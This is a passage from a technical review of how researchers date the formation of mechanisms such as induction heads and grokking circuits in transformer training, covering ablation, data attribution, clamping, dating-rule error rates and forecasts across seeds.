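Researchers tracing a mechanism to its training data need the onset interval and should search all the text up to its end. In the invented run, that means all the text before step 8,000, not just the text between steps 4,000 and 8,000. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads formed abruptly. Its team replaced influential examples from steps 1,400–1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential ones from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked better than random examples. The heads also kept developing when the team masked 95% of the examples in that window. The paper concludes that the heads form through steady accumulation, so the text in the onset interval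 need not be special.

The interval also helps in choosing which checkpoint to analyse. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) ranked training examples by their effect on a circuit. Examples chosen using a checkpoint saved while the circuit was forming improved the model's predictions more than those chosen using a finished circuit. According to the paper, this is because a finished model shows which path works, while a model still forming the circuit shows which examples help to build that path.

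A rule for monitoring training should require the score to stay above a threshold chosen in advance, but checkpoints must be close together so that this requirement doesn't delay detection too long. In the invented run, an alarm that requires three consecutive scores above 0.06 goes off at step 32,000, when the score has already reached 93% of its final value. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, also required three consecutive checkpoints but saved one every 100 steps early in training, so the requirement delayed detection by only 200 steps.

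The choice of measure can affect the date as much as the choice of rule. In Billa's small models, the log-probability of the correct answer reached its threshold 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Billa prefers accuracy for dating a capability, because the models could still barely do the tasks when log-probability reached its threshold. The earlier signal would be an advantage if the goal were to raise an alarm.

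Researchers who want to describe the finished mechanism need a convergence date, ideally for both the score and the set of components. If that date falls on one of the last checkpoints, as it does in the invented run and for OLMo's induction heads, they should use the final model.

Ordering two events requires dating both by the same rule, and the order should hold over a range of thresholds. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a project page that has not been peer reviewed, shows how easily the order can change. Its models learned to look up a value that follows a given key in the prompt. In a pilot run, accuracy passed 90% at epoch 28. The score for "routing", the attention head's ability to find the right place, passed 0.80 at epoch 27 and 0.85 at epoch 29. Routing therefore came before the behaviour with a threshold of 0.80, but after it with a threshold of 0.85.

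The differences were much larger in the main experiment, which had six runs. In one run, accuracy passed its threshold at epoch 28 and routing at epoch 114, while in another both passed at epoch 17. Varying the threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 didn't change any of the routing dates, but the later checkpoints were about eight epochs apart, so small shifts would not have shown. According to the page, the first of these models was probably using some form of routing all along, and its score took until epoch 114 to become clean enough to pass.

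## Testing whether the mechanism does its work at the claimed date

A prefix-matching score can date a change in where a head attends, but it cannot show that the model began to use the head at that date. Measuring the score again on new random sequences makes the date more precise, but a head that attends to the right token will score just as well even if it adds nothing to the prediction. The score can also miss a working mechanism, as it seems to have done in some of Aoyama and colleagues' artificial languages.

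Confirming a date therefore requires an intervention. Researchers can ablate the components in saved checkpoints and see when this starts to hurt performance, which shows when the model begins to rely on them. They can also change the training and see whether the date moves, which shows what made the components form when they did.

### Ablating before, at and after the date

If a set of heads began to do its work at the claimed date, removing it from an earlier checkpoint should do no more harm than removing other heads, and removing it from later checkpoints should do clearly more. The comparison heads should come from the same layers and be equally numerous, because removing any head from an early layer can disturb everything after it. The excess harm at checkpoint *t* is

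$$E(t) = \left[L_{-H}(t)-L(t)\right]-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[L_{-H_r}(t)-L(t)\right],$$

where *L* is the intact model's loss on the task, *L*₋H is its loss without the mechanism's heads, and *H*₁ to *H*_R are the random sets.

Small models have few matched sets of heads to compare with a circuit. Pythia-70M has eight heads per layer, so a circuit with one head in each of two layers has only 7 × 7 = 49 matched alternatives. Even if ablating the real pair does more harm than ablating any of these, a randomly chosen pair would rank first one time in 50. For two heads in the same layer, there are only 15 alternatives, and the chance is one in 16.

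Ablations at the checkpoint before the claimed date need a more sensitive measure than accuracy, such as loss or the correct token's logit. If the model cannot yet do the task, its accuracy is already zero and cannot fall, even if the mechanism makes a small contribution. It also helps to ablate the mechanism at more than one later checkpoint, because the model's reliance on it can keep growing after behaviour has settled, as it seemed to in Wilam's study of Python neurons.

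*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a peer-reviewed paper, reports such a test on Pythia-14M. Throughout training, the researchers gave the model sequences in which a random pattern A B C appears, followed by other tokens and then A B, and measured how far the logit of C fell when they set one induction head's output to zero. This drop grew over the same interval as the head's prefix-matching score, so for this head the score does show when the model began to rely on it.

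### Removing one part of a circuit

When a mechanism has several parts, researchers can also remove just one. Dong did this for seven capabilities, including copying, counting and subject–verb agreement, at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In 32 combinations of capability, checkpoint and model, the capability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. (The preprint gives the total number of combinations as 120, but 7 × 5 × 3 is 105.)

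If *K* parts contributed equally, removing one would leave 1 − 1/*K* of the capability, or 50–83% for the two to six parts that Dong counted. Removing one part actually left a median of 17%, and all 32 results were below the equal-share prediction. Removing a random head that was not a part left 100%. A stricter criterion, set in advance, required that at most 25% of the capability remain without the part and at least 80% without the random head. Of the 32 cases, 22 met it, and the other ten kept 25–48% without the part.

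This result follows partly from the method, because Dong identified the parts by ablating single heads and keeping those whose removal destroyed the capability. A head that contributed only modestly was unlikely to be included. The 32 cases also include neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, which are not independent, so the reported *p*-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ overstates the evidence. The conclusion is still plausible for circuits whose parts work in sequence. For example, an induction head has nothing to match if the previous-token head is missing.

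A score that averages over parts that must all work will date the mechanism too early. Suppose a previous-token head has reached 90% of its final strength and the head that copies the answer has reached 10%. The average is 0.5, enough to pass a common threshold, although the circuit can barely copy. The product (0.09) or the minimum (0.1) describes the circuit better. The prefix-matching score behaves somewhat like a minimum, since it is high only if both heads attend correctly, but it does not measure copying.

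### What ablation can get wrong

Ablating a component can make it seem unused if another component takes over its role. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they removed the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads that had contributed little, which they called "backup" heads, began to copy it.

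Redundancy can also grow during training, which makes it a particular problem for dating. Soon after copying emerged in the smallest Pythia model that Dong examined, only one previous-token head and one induction head were individually necessary. By the end of training in the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, no single head was necessary, since copying accuracy was still 95% after removing any one of them. The smallest group whose removal destroyed the ability had grown from one or two heads to three. A curve of single-head effects would therefore fall late in training, which could be misread as the mechanism fading when the model had actually acquired spare copies. Dong recommends looking for the parts shortly after the capability appears. At later checkpoints, researchers need to ablate heads in groups.

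The opposite error occurs when an ablation does damage unrelated to the mechanism. Later layers adapt to the outputs that earlier heads normally produce, so setting one head's output to zero can give them inputs unlike any that occurred in training. Suppose a head adds about 5 units along some direction at every position, plus an amount between −1 and 1 that depends on the token. Later layers can come to treat the 5 as a constant. Setting the head's output to zero removes both the constant and the token-dependent information, and losing the constant may cause most of the harm. The head would then look necessary before it carried any useful information, and the mechanism would be dated too early.

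Replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs removes only the part that varies between inputs. Researchers should recalculate this average at each checkpoint, because it changes as the model learns. They can also substitute the head's output on a different input, as Yao and colleagues did when they swapped activity between sentences about a "key" and "keys". The substituted output is then realistic, though its combination with the rest of the network's activity may not be. Ablating random heads is an imperfect control, because removing a head with a small output does little harm. The comparison is fairer if the random heads are matched by output size as well as by layer. If several kinds of ablation give the same date, that date is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

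### A mechanism that grows before test accuracy

Researchers who understand a mechanism's mathematics can remove its contribution without choosing specific heads or neurons. The best-known example is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for thousands of epochs and then jumped.

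The finished network treats each number as an angle. It represents *a* by the sine and cosine of *w_k a*, where *w_k* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. Trigonometric identities let it combine the angles of *a* and *b* into the angle of their sum. Its logit for each possible answer *c* is then approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

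where α_k is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. One frequency alone would not be enough. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in detail uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

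The team used this formula to split the logits in two at every checkpoint. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five frequencies and the constant term, which shows how well the network would do with the trigonometric mechanism alone. For the *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well memorisation alone would do. These are also ablations, but they act on a computation wherever in the network it takes place.

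They found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops sharply |

During circuit formation, the network's performance on its training pairs stays the same, but it gradually relies less on memorisation and more on the trigonometric mechanism. Test loss barely changes because the memorised part of the network still adds large errors to the logits of unseen pairs. Weight decay then removes the memorised part, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. A date based on test accuracy would therefore mark this cleanup, about 8,000 epochs after the mechanism began to form.

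The method works only in retrospect, because the team had to find the five frequencies in the finished network before tracing them back through training, and networks trained from other random seeds learn different frequencies. It also cannot identify a mechanism that was useful early in training but later disappeared, because it counts any frequency outside the final five as part of the remainder.

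Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for hidden progress of this kind without assuming any particular mechanism. They split each network into its last layer, the "readout", and the layers before it. The earlier layers produce a representation of the input, which the readout turns into an answer. To measure the representation's quality, they projected it at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and found the smallest number at which flat boundaries still separated the classes at least half the time. They call this number the critical dimension, and a lower value means that the classes are easier to tell apart.

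They applied this to modular addition, to combining permutations of five objects, and to finding whether an odd or even number of three hidden bits are set. In every task and architecture, the critical dimension fell gradually, with roughly 20–80% of the fall on training examples and 5–50% on test examples coming before test accuracy began to rise. The test figures matter more, because a network that only memorises also learns to separate its training examples. The test figures broadly support Nanda and colleagues' account, but at the low end nearly all the improvement on unseen inputs came during or after the jump in test accuracy. Before the jump, updates to the readout also favoured training examples over test examples, which helps explain why the better representation had not yet improved test accuracy.

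Chou and colleagues also found a case in which the network's representation got worse during the plateau. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had reported grokking on the MNIST digits after multiplying the network's initial weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment, the critical dimension rose before the jump, and even the best linear readout they could fit to the representation lost accuracy. With normal initial weights and the full training set, both the deterioration and the delay disappeared, and they attribute the delay to the original setup. In such a case, the late rise in accuracy shows when the network recovered from a bad start, and it would be misguided to search for a mechanism forming during the plateau.

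The critical dimension cannot date a specific mechanism, because any change that separates the classes lowers it. It can show whether the network is still making progress while accuracy is flat, and so whether it is worth looking for an earlier date.

### Changing the data to move the date

If certain training examples helped a mechanism form, removing them should make it form later and repeating them should make it form earlier. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested this by retraining four Pythia models.

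They first located the formation window of one induction head in each model, using their noise floor of about 0.1. This floor is far above the 0.014 calculated earlier for 50-token sequences, mainly because this test repeats sequences of only 8 to 20 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over these sequences would score about 0.05 on average.

Next, they ranked the training sequences by their estimated influence on the head,

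$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f,$$

where *L*(*z*) is the loss on sequence *z*, *f* is how strongly the head promotes the correct token in repeated text, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only the head's own weights. A positive value means that giving the sequence more weight in training should strengthen the head's copying. The team then retrained each model with the highest-ranked sequences masked, so that the model could not learn from them, or with extra copies of them added.

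| Model | Steps analysed | Sequences ranked | Sequences masked | Copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 900 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 at step 800 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 700 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 at step 600 |

Masking the influential sequences delayed or weakened the rise in prefix matching, and adding copies of them made it happen earlier. Masking or adding the same number of random sequences had little effect. This control matters most for the additions, because adding 100,000 sequences amounts to almost 98 extra training steps. The same interventions had similar effects on previous-token heads.

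The most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of apparent gibberish. Simple repetition does not fully explain their effect, because a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and similar domains and entropy was less effective. The team also had a language model extract templates from the top 2,000 sequences for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window by about 10–16% in all four models.

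The head's score eventually reached a similar level whether the head was masked or boosted, so the influential sequences affected when the head formed but not whether it formed. The intervention would shift a date based on onset or on a fixed score level, but a comparison of final scores would not show its effect.

Tracking a single head can be misleading in larger models. In Pythia-14M, the interventions changed each head's score by at most about 0.1, and most heads' scores moved in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if they had taken over its function. When one head's date is delayed, another head may therefore be performing that function, so it is safer to also track the best score across all heads.

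In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and the team describes this as direct causal evidence that the heads support it. This evidence is stronger than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other components, and the team acknowledges that hidden confounders remain possible. Ablating the induction heads in both the boosted and the ordinary model would test the claim further. If the heads were responsible, most of the difference in in-context learning between the two models should disappear.

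Dong controlled when induction heads formed by changing the training data. Dong started from Pythia models that had not yet formed induction heads, trained them on plain text, and at a chosen step switched to a mixture that included passages of repeated tokens. The heads formed after the switch in all ten runs and never formed without it. In the 70-million-parameter model, none of 12 runs formed the heads when the share of repeated text was 26% or less, but four of five did at 28%. Raising the share from 30% to 50% cut the wait from about 1,400 steps to about 470. The original Pythia models formed induction heads from plain text, but Dong's runs processed far fewer tokens per step, so the exact shares should not be taken as general limits.

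### Influence between tokens as a separate signal

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* gives evidence of the same event without using attention scores. At each checkpoint, the team sampled many slightly different sets of weights and measured the covariance between the losses on pairs of tokens. They define the influence between two tokens as the negative of this covariance, so a large negative value means that learning one token helps with the other.

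The theory predicts a peak in this covariance during a transition. Suppose the sampled weights are split between an old state and a new one, with a share π in the new state, and that moving to the new state changes the tokens' losses by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The split then adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

to the covariance. If both losses are 2 nats lower in the new state, this term is 0.36 when a tenth of the samples are in the new state and 1.0 when half are. The peak should be largest for the tokens that the new mechanism predicts best.

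In Pythia, the influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to strengthen at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000, and then declined. The team links the start of this rise to the formation of the induction circuit. But step 128 corresponds to only about 270 million tokens, whereas Aoyama and Wilcox date the change in Pythia to about 2 billion. The early rise could reflect a precursor of the circuit, or something simpler, such as a higher predicted probability for any recent token. The peak at step 30,000 is also hard to interpret as the midpoint of the circuit's formation, since prefix-matching scores had risen long before.

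The signal is independent of attention but not of behaviour, because the team selected tokens that continue a repeated pattern. Any mechanism that exploits repetition could produce it, so it is better suited to showing that something related to induction changed than to confirming when particular heads formed.

The study also found that, in a small language model trained from scratch, giving extra weight to induction patterns just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation more than doing so earlier. This is consistent with the finding in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that influential examples from any part of training worked as replacements, because those replacements all went into the same window and only their original position in the training data differed. Together, the experiments suggest that it matters when the model sees a useful example, but not where in the training data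 the example came from.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Researchers can also intervene on a circuit while the network is learning it. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small transformer to label an image by copying from labelled examples. Throughout training, they held chosen activations at set values, which they call "clamping", while the rest of the network learned. They borrowed the idea from optogenetics, which uses light to switch brain cells on or off.

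"What needs to go right for an induction head?" identifies three subcircuits that an induction head needs. One carries information forward from the previous token, another matches the query against that information, and the last copies the label to the output. The paper concludes that the interaction between the three produces the abrupt change in loss, and uses the subcircuits to explain why the timing of the change depends on the training data.

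A simple model shows why clamping moves the date. Let three strengths *a*, *b* and *c* multiply to give the circuit's output, whose ideal value is 1, and let each move down the slope of the error ½(1 − *abc*)². Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc,$$

and the equations for *b* and *c* have the same form. Each strength grows slowly while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1, the output reaches one half at time 9.1, after a long plateau. With one strength held at 1 from the start, this happens at 2.3, and with two held at 1, it happens at 0.6 and there is no plateau at all. Clamping a necessary part at its ideal value should therefore bring the date forward, while clamping an irrelevant one should leave it roughly where it was.

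Clamping a part at zero is harder to interpret. If the circuit still forms, the network may have found another way to do the task that it would never have used otherwise. The result shows that the network can learn the task without the part, but an ordinary run may still depend on that part.

Singh and colleagues also found that several induction heads formed and that their contributions added up. This fits with Dong's result if we distinguish the steps of a circuit from heads that duplicate the same step. Losing any one step stops the whole computation, but duplicate heads can each contribute part of a step's effect, so losing one removes only that part. It is therefore reasonable to add or average scores across duplicate heads, but not across the steps of a circuit.

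Dong found that the longer a model had trained on plain text before the switch to repeated passages, the longer it took to form induction heads. It took about 500 steps with no delay and about 1,100 after a delay of 600 steps. After 3,600 steps of plain text, a 70-million-parameter model formed none in another 4,400 steps. Dong suspected that its heads had become stuck in other attention patterns and, in a final experiment, reset some of the weights partway through training. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to form induction heads in six of six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what heads copy restored it in none. The date of formation in these runs therefore depended on whether heads could still change where they attend, as well as on the data.

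## Testing the dating rule itself

A rule for dating formation can give a date for a run in which the mechanism never formed (a false alarm), give no date for a run in which it did (a miss), or give a date that is too early or too late. Researchers can measure these errors only where they know the right answer. To create such cases, they can train networks that cannot form the mechanism, or alter real curves so that an event happens at a known point. In an ordinary run nobody knows the true date, so researchers can check only whether the estimate stays roughly the same with a different seed, level or set of checkpoints.

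### Runs in which nothing can form

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small transformers would learn to copy from repeated text. An induction head needs a previous-token head, so Howe set an alarm to trigger when the best previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not form induction heads. Ten were trained on the same artificial language as the other networks but without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The rule produced no false alarms. In the ten networks without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

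This success depended on the language. In the first language, the next token depended only on the current one, apart from the repetition, so a previous-token head was useful only as part of an induction circuit. Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depended on the previous one, which made the head useful on its own. In this language, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten networks that could not form induction heads. A stricter rule, which Howe had fixed in advance, also required copying to have begun to improve at the same evaluation, and it raised no false alarms in either language.

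A false-alarm rate therefore describes a rule together with the runs used to test it, and is weak evidence about runs of a different kind. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. With no false alarms in ten runs, the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to 31%. Howe had 33 such runs across all the experiments, which lowers the limit to about 11%, still too high to call the rate "certified", as Howe does.

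### False alarms, misses and lead time

A rule can avoid false alarms by rarely raising an alarm, so its false-alarm rate means little without its miss rate. If the rule is meant to give warning, its lead time also matters. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports all three.

They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps and dated grokking to the first step at which test accuracy passed 99%. They wanted a signal that would rise before then. Every two steps, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They then fitted a linear model to the changes in these probabilities over each 500-step window. The signal is the residual, the part of the changes that the linear model does not reproduce.

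The table gives the results for 17 runs with new random seeds, of which five grokked and 12 did not. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes before the grokking date.

| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
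| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

The team had chosen the middle rule as its main one. The 95% intervals for that rule are very wide, at 28–99.5% for detections and 21–79% for false alarms. The median lead of 1,068 steps leaves out the fifth grokking run, in which the alarm came after grokking. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps.

On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of five grokking runs and raised no false alarms in 11 others. Even if the true rates were at the bottom of their intervals, the chance of no alarms in 16 independent runs would be only about 1.4%. The rule therefore seems to behave differently on different sets of seeds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second set does not support their choice of threshold.

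Some of the false alarms may have come from runs that would have grokked later. A run counts as non-grokking if it has not grokked by step 6,000, but some of the team's networks without weight decay took more than 500,000 steps to generalise. Howe separates runs that might succeed with more training from runs that cannot, because an alarm in the first kind may be early rather than wrong.

The result of a test can also depend on how success is measured. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The residual got 0.93 on the 17 new runs. On an overlapping group of 22 runs, using each run's highest residual as its score, it got 0.41, while the overall size of the network's weights got 0.98. Wang and colleagues conclude that weight size better predicts which runs will grok,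 and recommend the residual only for finding the part of a run where the change happens.

### Runs that have not formed the mechanism yet

Leaving out runs that have not formed the mechanism by the end of training also biases formation dates. Suppose that four of five runs form a mechanism at 2, 3, 4 and 7 thousand steps, and the fifth has not formed it when training stops at 10 thousand. The fifth date is censored, but it must be later than the other four, so the median of all five runs is 4 thousand steps. Dropping the fifth run gives a median of 3.5 thousand, which is too early.

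The mean is harder to recover. Dropping the fifth run gives a mean of 4 thousand steps, and treating it as having formed the mechanism at 10 thousand gives 5.2 thousand. Both are too low. If the fifth run took 50 thousand steps, the true mean would be 13.2 thousand.

Estimating the mean requires an assumption about how long the late runs would take. Dong assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution after some minimum delay. If *d* runs formed the mechanism, the earliest at *t*_min, the estimate is

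$$\hat\mu = t_{\min} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (t_i - t_{\min}),$$

where *tᵢ* is the formation time or, for an undated run, the time at which training stopped. In the example, this gives 2 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 8)/4 = 6 thousand steps. In Dong's double-length experiments, these estimates turned out to be within 0.2–10% of the new means. The assumption would be a poor one for runs that all form the mechanism at nearly the same time.

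The median requires no such assumption, but it can be calculated only if at least half the runs form the mechanism. If three of the five runs had not formed it, we would know only that the median was above 10 thousand steps.

Counting undated runs as the slowest also works only if they trained at least as long as the median. Suppose that two of five runs crashed at 1 thousand steps, and the others formed the mechanism at 3, 5 and 7 thousand. Treating the crashed runs as the slowest gives a median of 7 thousand, although they provide no information about what happens after the first thousand steps. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics, handles this by counting each run only while it is under observation. At each formation date it multiplies the share of runs still without the mechanism by

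$$1 - \frac{\text{runs forming it at that date}}{\text{runs still under observation without it}}.$$

The share falls to 2/3 at 3,000 steps and to 1/3 at 5,000, so the median is 5,000 steps. This estimate assumes that the crashes were unrelated to how soon a run would have formed the mechanism.

### Variation between seeds

In some settings, a date from a single run is nearly enough, because the date varies little between runs. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seed. They learned to copy at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400, so the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. In Wang and colleagues' main setting, nine networks grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps.

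Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they found that capabilities appeared abruptly, at steps that depended on the initial weights. Larger models acquired them earlier and on more seeds. Smaller models are therefore likely to have both censoring and variation between seeds, and averaging only the successful seeds would make them appear to learn faster than they do.

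Dong measured the spread in waiting times with 60 seeds per setting on an artificial task. In the easiest setting, the standard deviation was only 7% of the mean. In the two hardest, the waiting times were close to the exponential distribution expected for random escape over a barrier. Averaging over five seeds would leave a standard error of about 3% of the mean in the easiest setting and about 45% with exponential waiting times. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the mechanism, and one has to run a few to estimate it.

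### Changing the level, the interpolation and the checkpoints

In the main forecast, Dong predicts when the induction head forms from when the previous-token head forms. These are the two parts of the induction circuit, and Dong dates each by its first crossing of 0.5. From five Pythia models, Dong estimated that the induction head's date is 1.241 times the previous-token head's. Dong then kept this ratio fixed and used it to predict the induction head's date in six other Pythia models, five trained on a deduplicated version of the data and one larger than any of the first five. All six predictions were within 25%, the margin Dong had set in advance, and the median error was 5.0%.

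Dong's six combinations of level and interpolation gave median errors of 4.4% to 13.0% on the held-out models. The forecast therefore worked in all six versions, though the median error varied about threefold.

The result also depends heavily on the checkpoints, which are the same in all six versions. Howe measured the same family and found an induction score of 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The date for any level between those scores must therefore be interpolated. Logarithmic interpolation gives about 1.3 billion tokens for a level of 0.3, 1.5 billion for 0.5 and 1.8 billion for 0.7. The previous-token score was 0.37 at the earlier checkpoint, so it would also cross 0.5 between the two. If Dong's scores were similar, the ratio of 1.241 depends heavily on how the scores are interpolated between these checkpoints.

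The held-out models are also easier to predict than they seem. Howe found that all five sets of Pythia checkpoints in the study, covering three model sizes and both versions of the data, changed at the same checkpoint. Predicting the same date for every model, without using the previous-token head, might therefore have worked about as well. In Dong's comparison, predictions from 200 random heads had a median error of 42.5%, against 8.7% for the previous-token head, but a constant date would be harder to beat. OLMo 1B is a better test because it comes from another family. Its ratio was 1.244, very close to the frozen value, but it is only one model.

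A more direct test of the effect of spacing is to delete most of the checkpoints from a run that has many and date the mechanism again. Without interpolation, the first checkpoint above the level comes half a gap after the true crossing on average. If the checkpoints are at doubling intervals, its training step can be up to twice that of the crossing and is typically about 1.4 times it. Repeating the test with different checkpoints deleted shows how much the date depends on where the remaining ones fall.

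Faulty measurements can produce wrong dates under any rule. Dong noticed that a model's step-0 checkpoint, which should have been random, scored like a trained model, and found that one download site was supplying the same weights for every checkpoint. Dong also found that calculating attention at low numerical precision made the scores collapse. Checking that the score is at its noise floor at step 0 would catch the first problem but not the second.

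Dong acknowledges that the study covers only two model families and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that many of the other experiments had only two to five runs per condition. The theory behind the forecast treats formation as a rare random event that becomes harder as more parts must form together. To derive exponential waiting times, it assumes "mixing", which means roughly that the network explores its possible states so thoroughly before formation that its earlier history stops mattering. Nobody has proved that mixing occurs in transformers. The waiting times in the hardest settings are consistent with it, but Dong notes that they cannot prove it. The measured ratio does not depend on this assumption and would remain a useful regularity even if the theory were wrong.

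### A separate forecast for each run

Howe's 30 networks provide a better test of forecasting, because they share every setting except the seed. Aoyama and colleagues' fitted law would give all of them the same date. Howe dated the event to when the advantage from copying, measured on the model's predictions, reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. Howe chose an absolute threshold because an earlier one, set at half of each run's highest score, had failed twice, once because of a single outlier late in a Pythia run.

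The previous-token alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the event as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, since a forecast needs both accuracy and lead time.

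Howe then used the alarm to predict an interval for the event, using split conformal prediction. Howe measured the forecast errors on 15 calibration runs to set a margin, then tested that margin on 15 other runs. With 15 calibration runs, 90% coverage requires using the largest error as the margin. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the event in all 15 test runs. It is 300 steps wide, while the events were spread over 1,750 steps, so the alarm adds information about when the event happens in each run.

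Next, Howe froze the rule, recorded the criteria for success publicly and trained new networks:

| Change from the original runs | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same type | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The required result was 7 of 10. Howe recorded these plans in a public code repository, with no outside body overseeing them.

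Both tests happened to leave the overall pace of learning about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event grew 2.27 times, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. A fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps would have failed in these runs. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, which suggested multiplying the alarm date by a constant instead of adding a fixed number of steps. The new interval, 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm date, contained all five events in a final test with another learning rate.

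That last result is less impressive because the new interval is wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. For an alarm at step 5,400, it would cover about steps 6,000 to 7,300, most of the range in which the original 30 networks learned to copy. The interval is useful when the pace of training changes but adds little to a forecast for a familiar configuration.

In Howe's work on grokking, an alarm based on the size of the weights worked in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero in runs where Howe intervened on that size. Any calibrated rule therefore needs new tests when the training method changes.

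### What a good forecast says about the definition

If an earlier measurement predicts a formation date in new runs, the date cannot be mostly noise and must depend on the run in a repeatable way. Howe's results show this for small networks, and Dong's suggest it for larger ones.

A successful forecast does not show that the chosen level is the right one for defining "formation". In the magnet example, a weaker start delayed every date by about 230 steps, whether the level was 10% or 99%, so a measurement of the starting strength would predict all of these dates equally well.

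Nor does it show that the mechanism is complete, or even that it is the intended one. Dong's artificial task provides a clear example. Certain tokens in each sequence were the sum, modulo 64, of the *K* tokens before them, and a network had formed the mechanism when it predicted more than half of these sums correctly. But if two sums occur in a row, subtracting one from the other gives

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1} \pmod{64},$$

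so a network can work out the answer from just two earlier tokens, however large *K* is. Dong tested the networks at positions where this shortcut fails. With *K* = 2, their accuracy there was 94% of what it was elsewhere. With *K* = 3 it was 11%, and with *K* = 4 only 3%, so those networks had learned the shortcut. Their dates were nevertheless very repeatable. The median for *K* = 3 was 1,725 steps in the original experiment and 1,738 in a replication. Dong withdrew these dates as measurements of the intended mechanism.

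Finding out what formed therefore requires an intervention, such as removing one part at a time, as Dong did. Baherwani and colleagues instead copied learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint, and the capability appeared sooner than it otherwise would have. This shows that the capability's timing depends on those patterns more convincingly than a forecast could.

A failed forecast would not show that a definition is wrong either. If a mechanism forms by random escape over a barrier, its date may be unpredictable until shortly before it forms, even though the network clearly lacks the mechanism before that date and has it afterwards. The successful forecasts are compatible with the claim by Baherwani and colleagues that timing is random, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. A date can depend on chance at the start of training and become predictable once a precursor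 has formed. In Howe's runs, most of the wait had passed by the time the precursor formed.

### What a reported date should state

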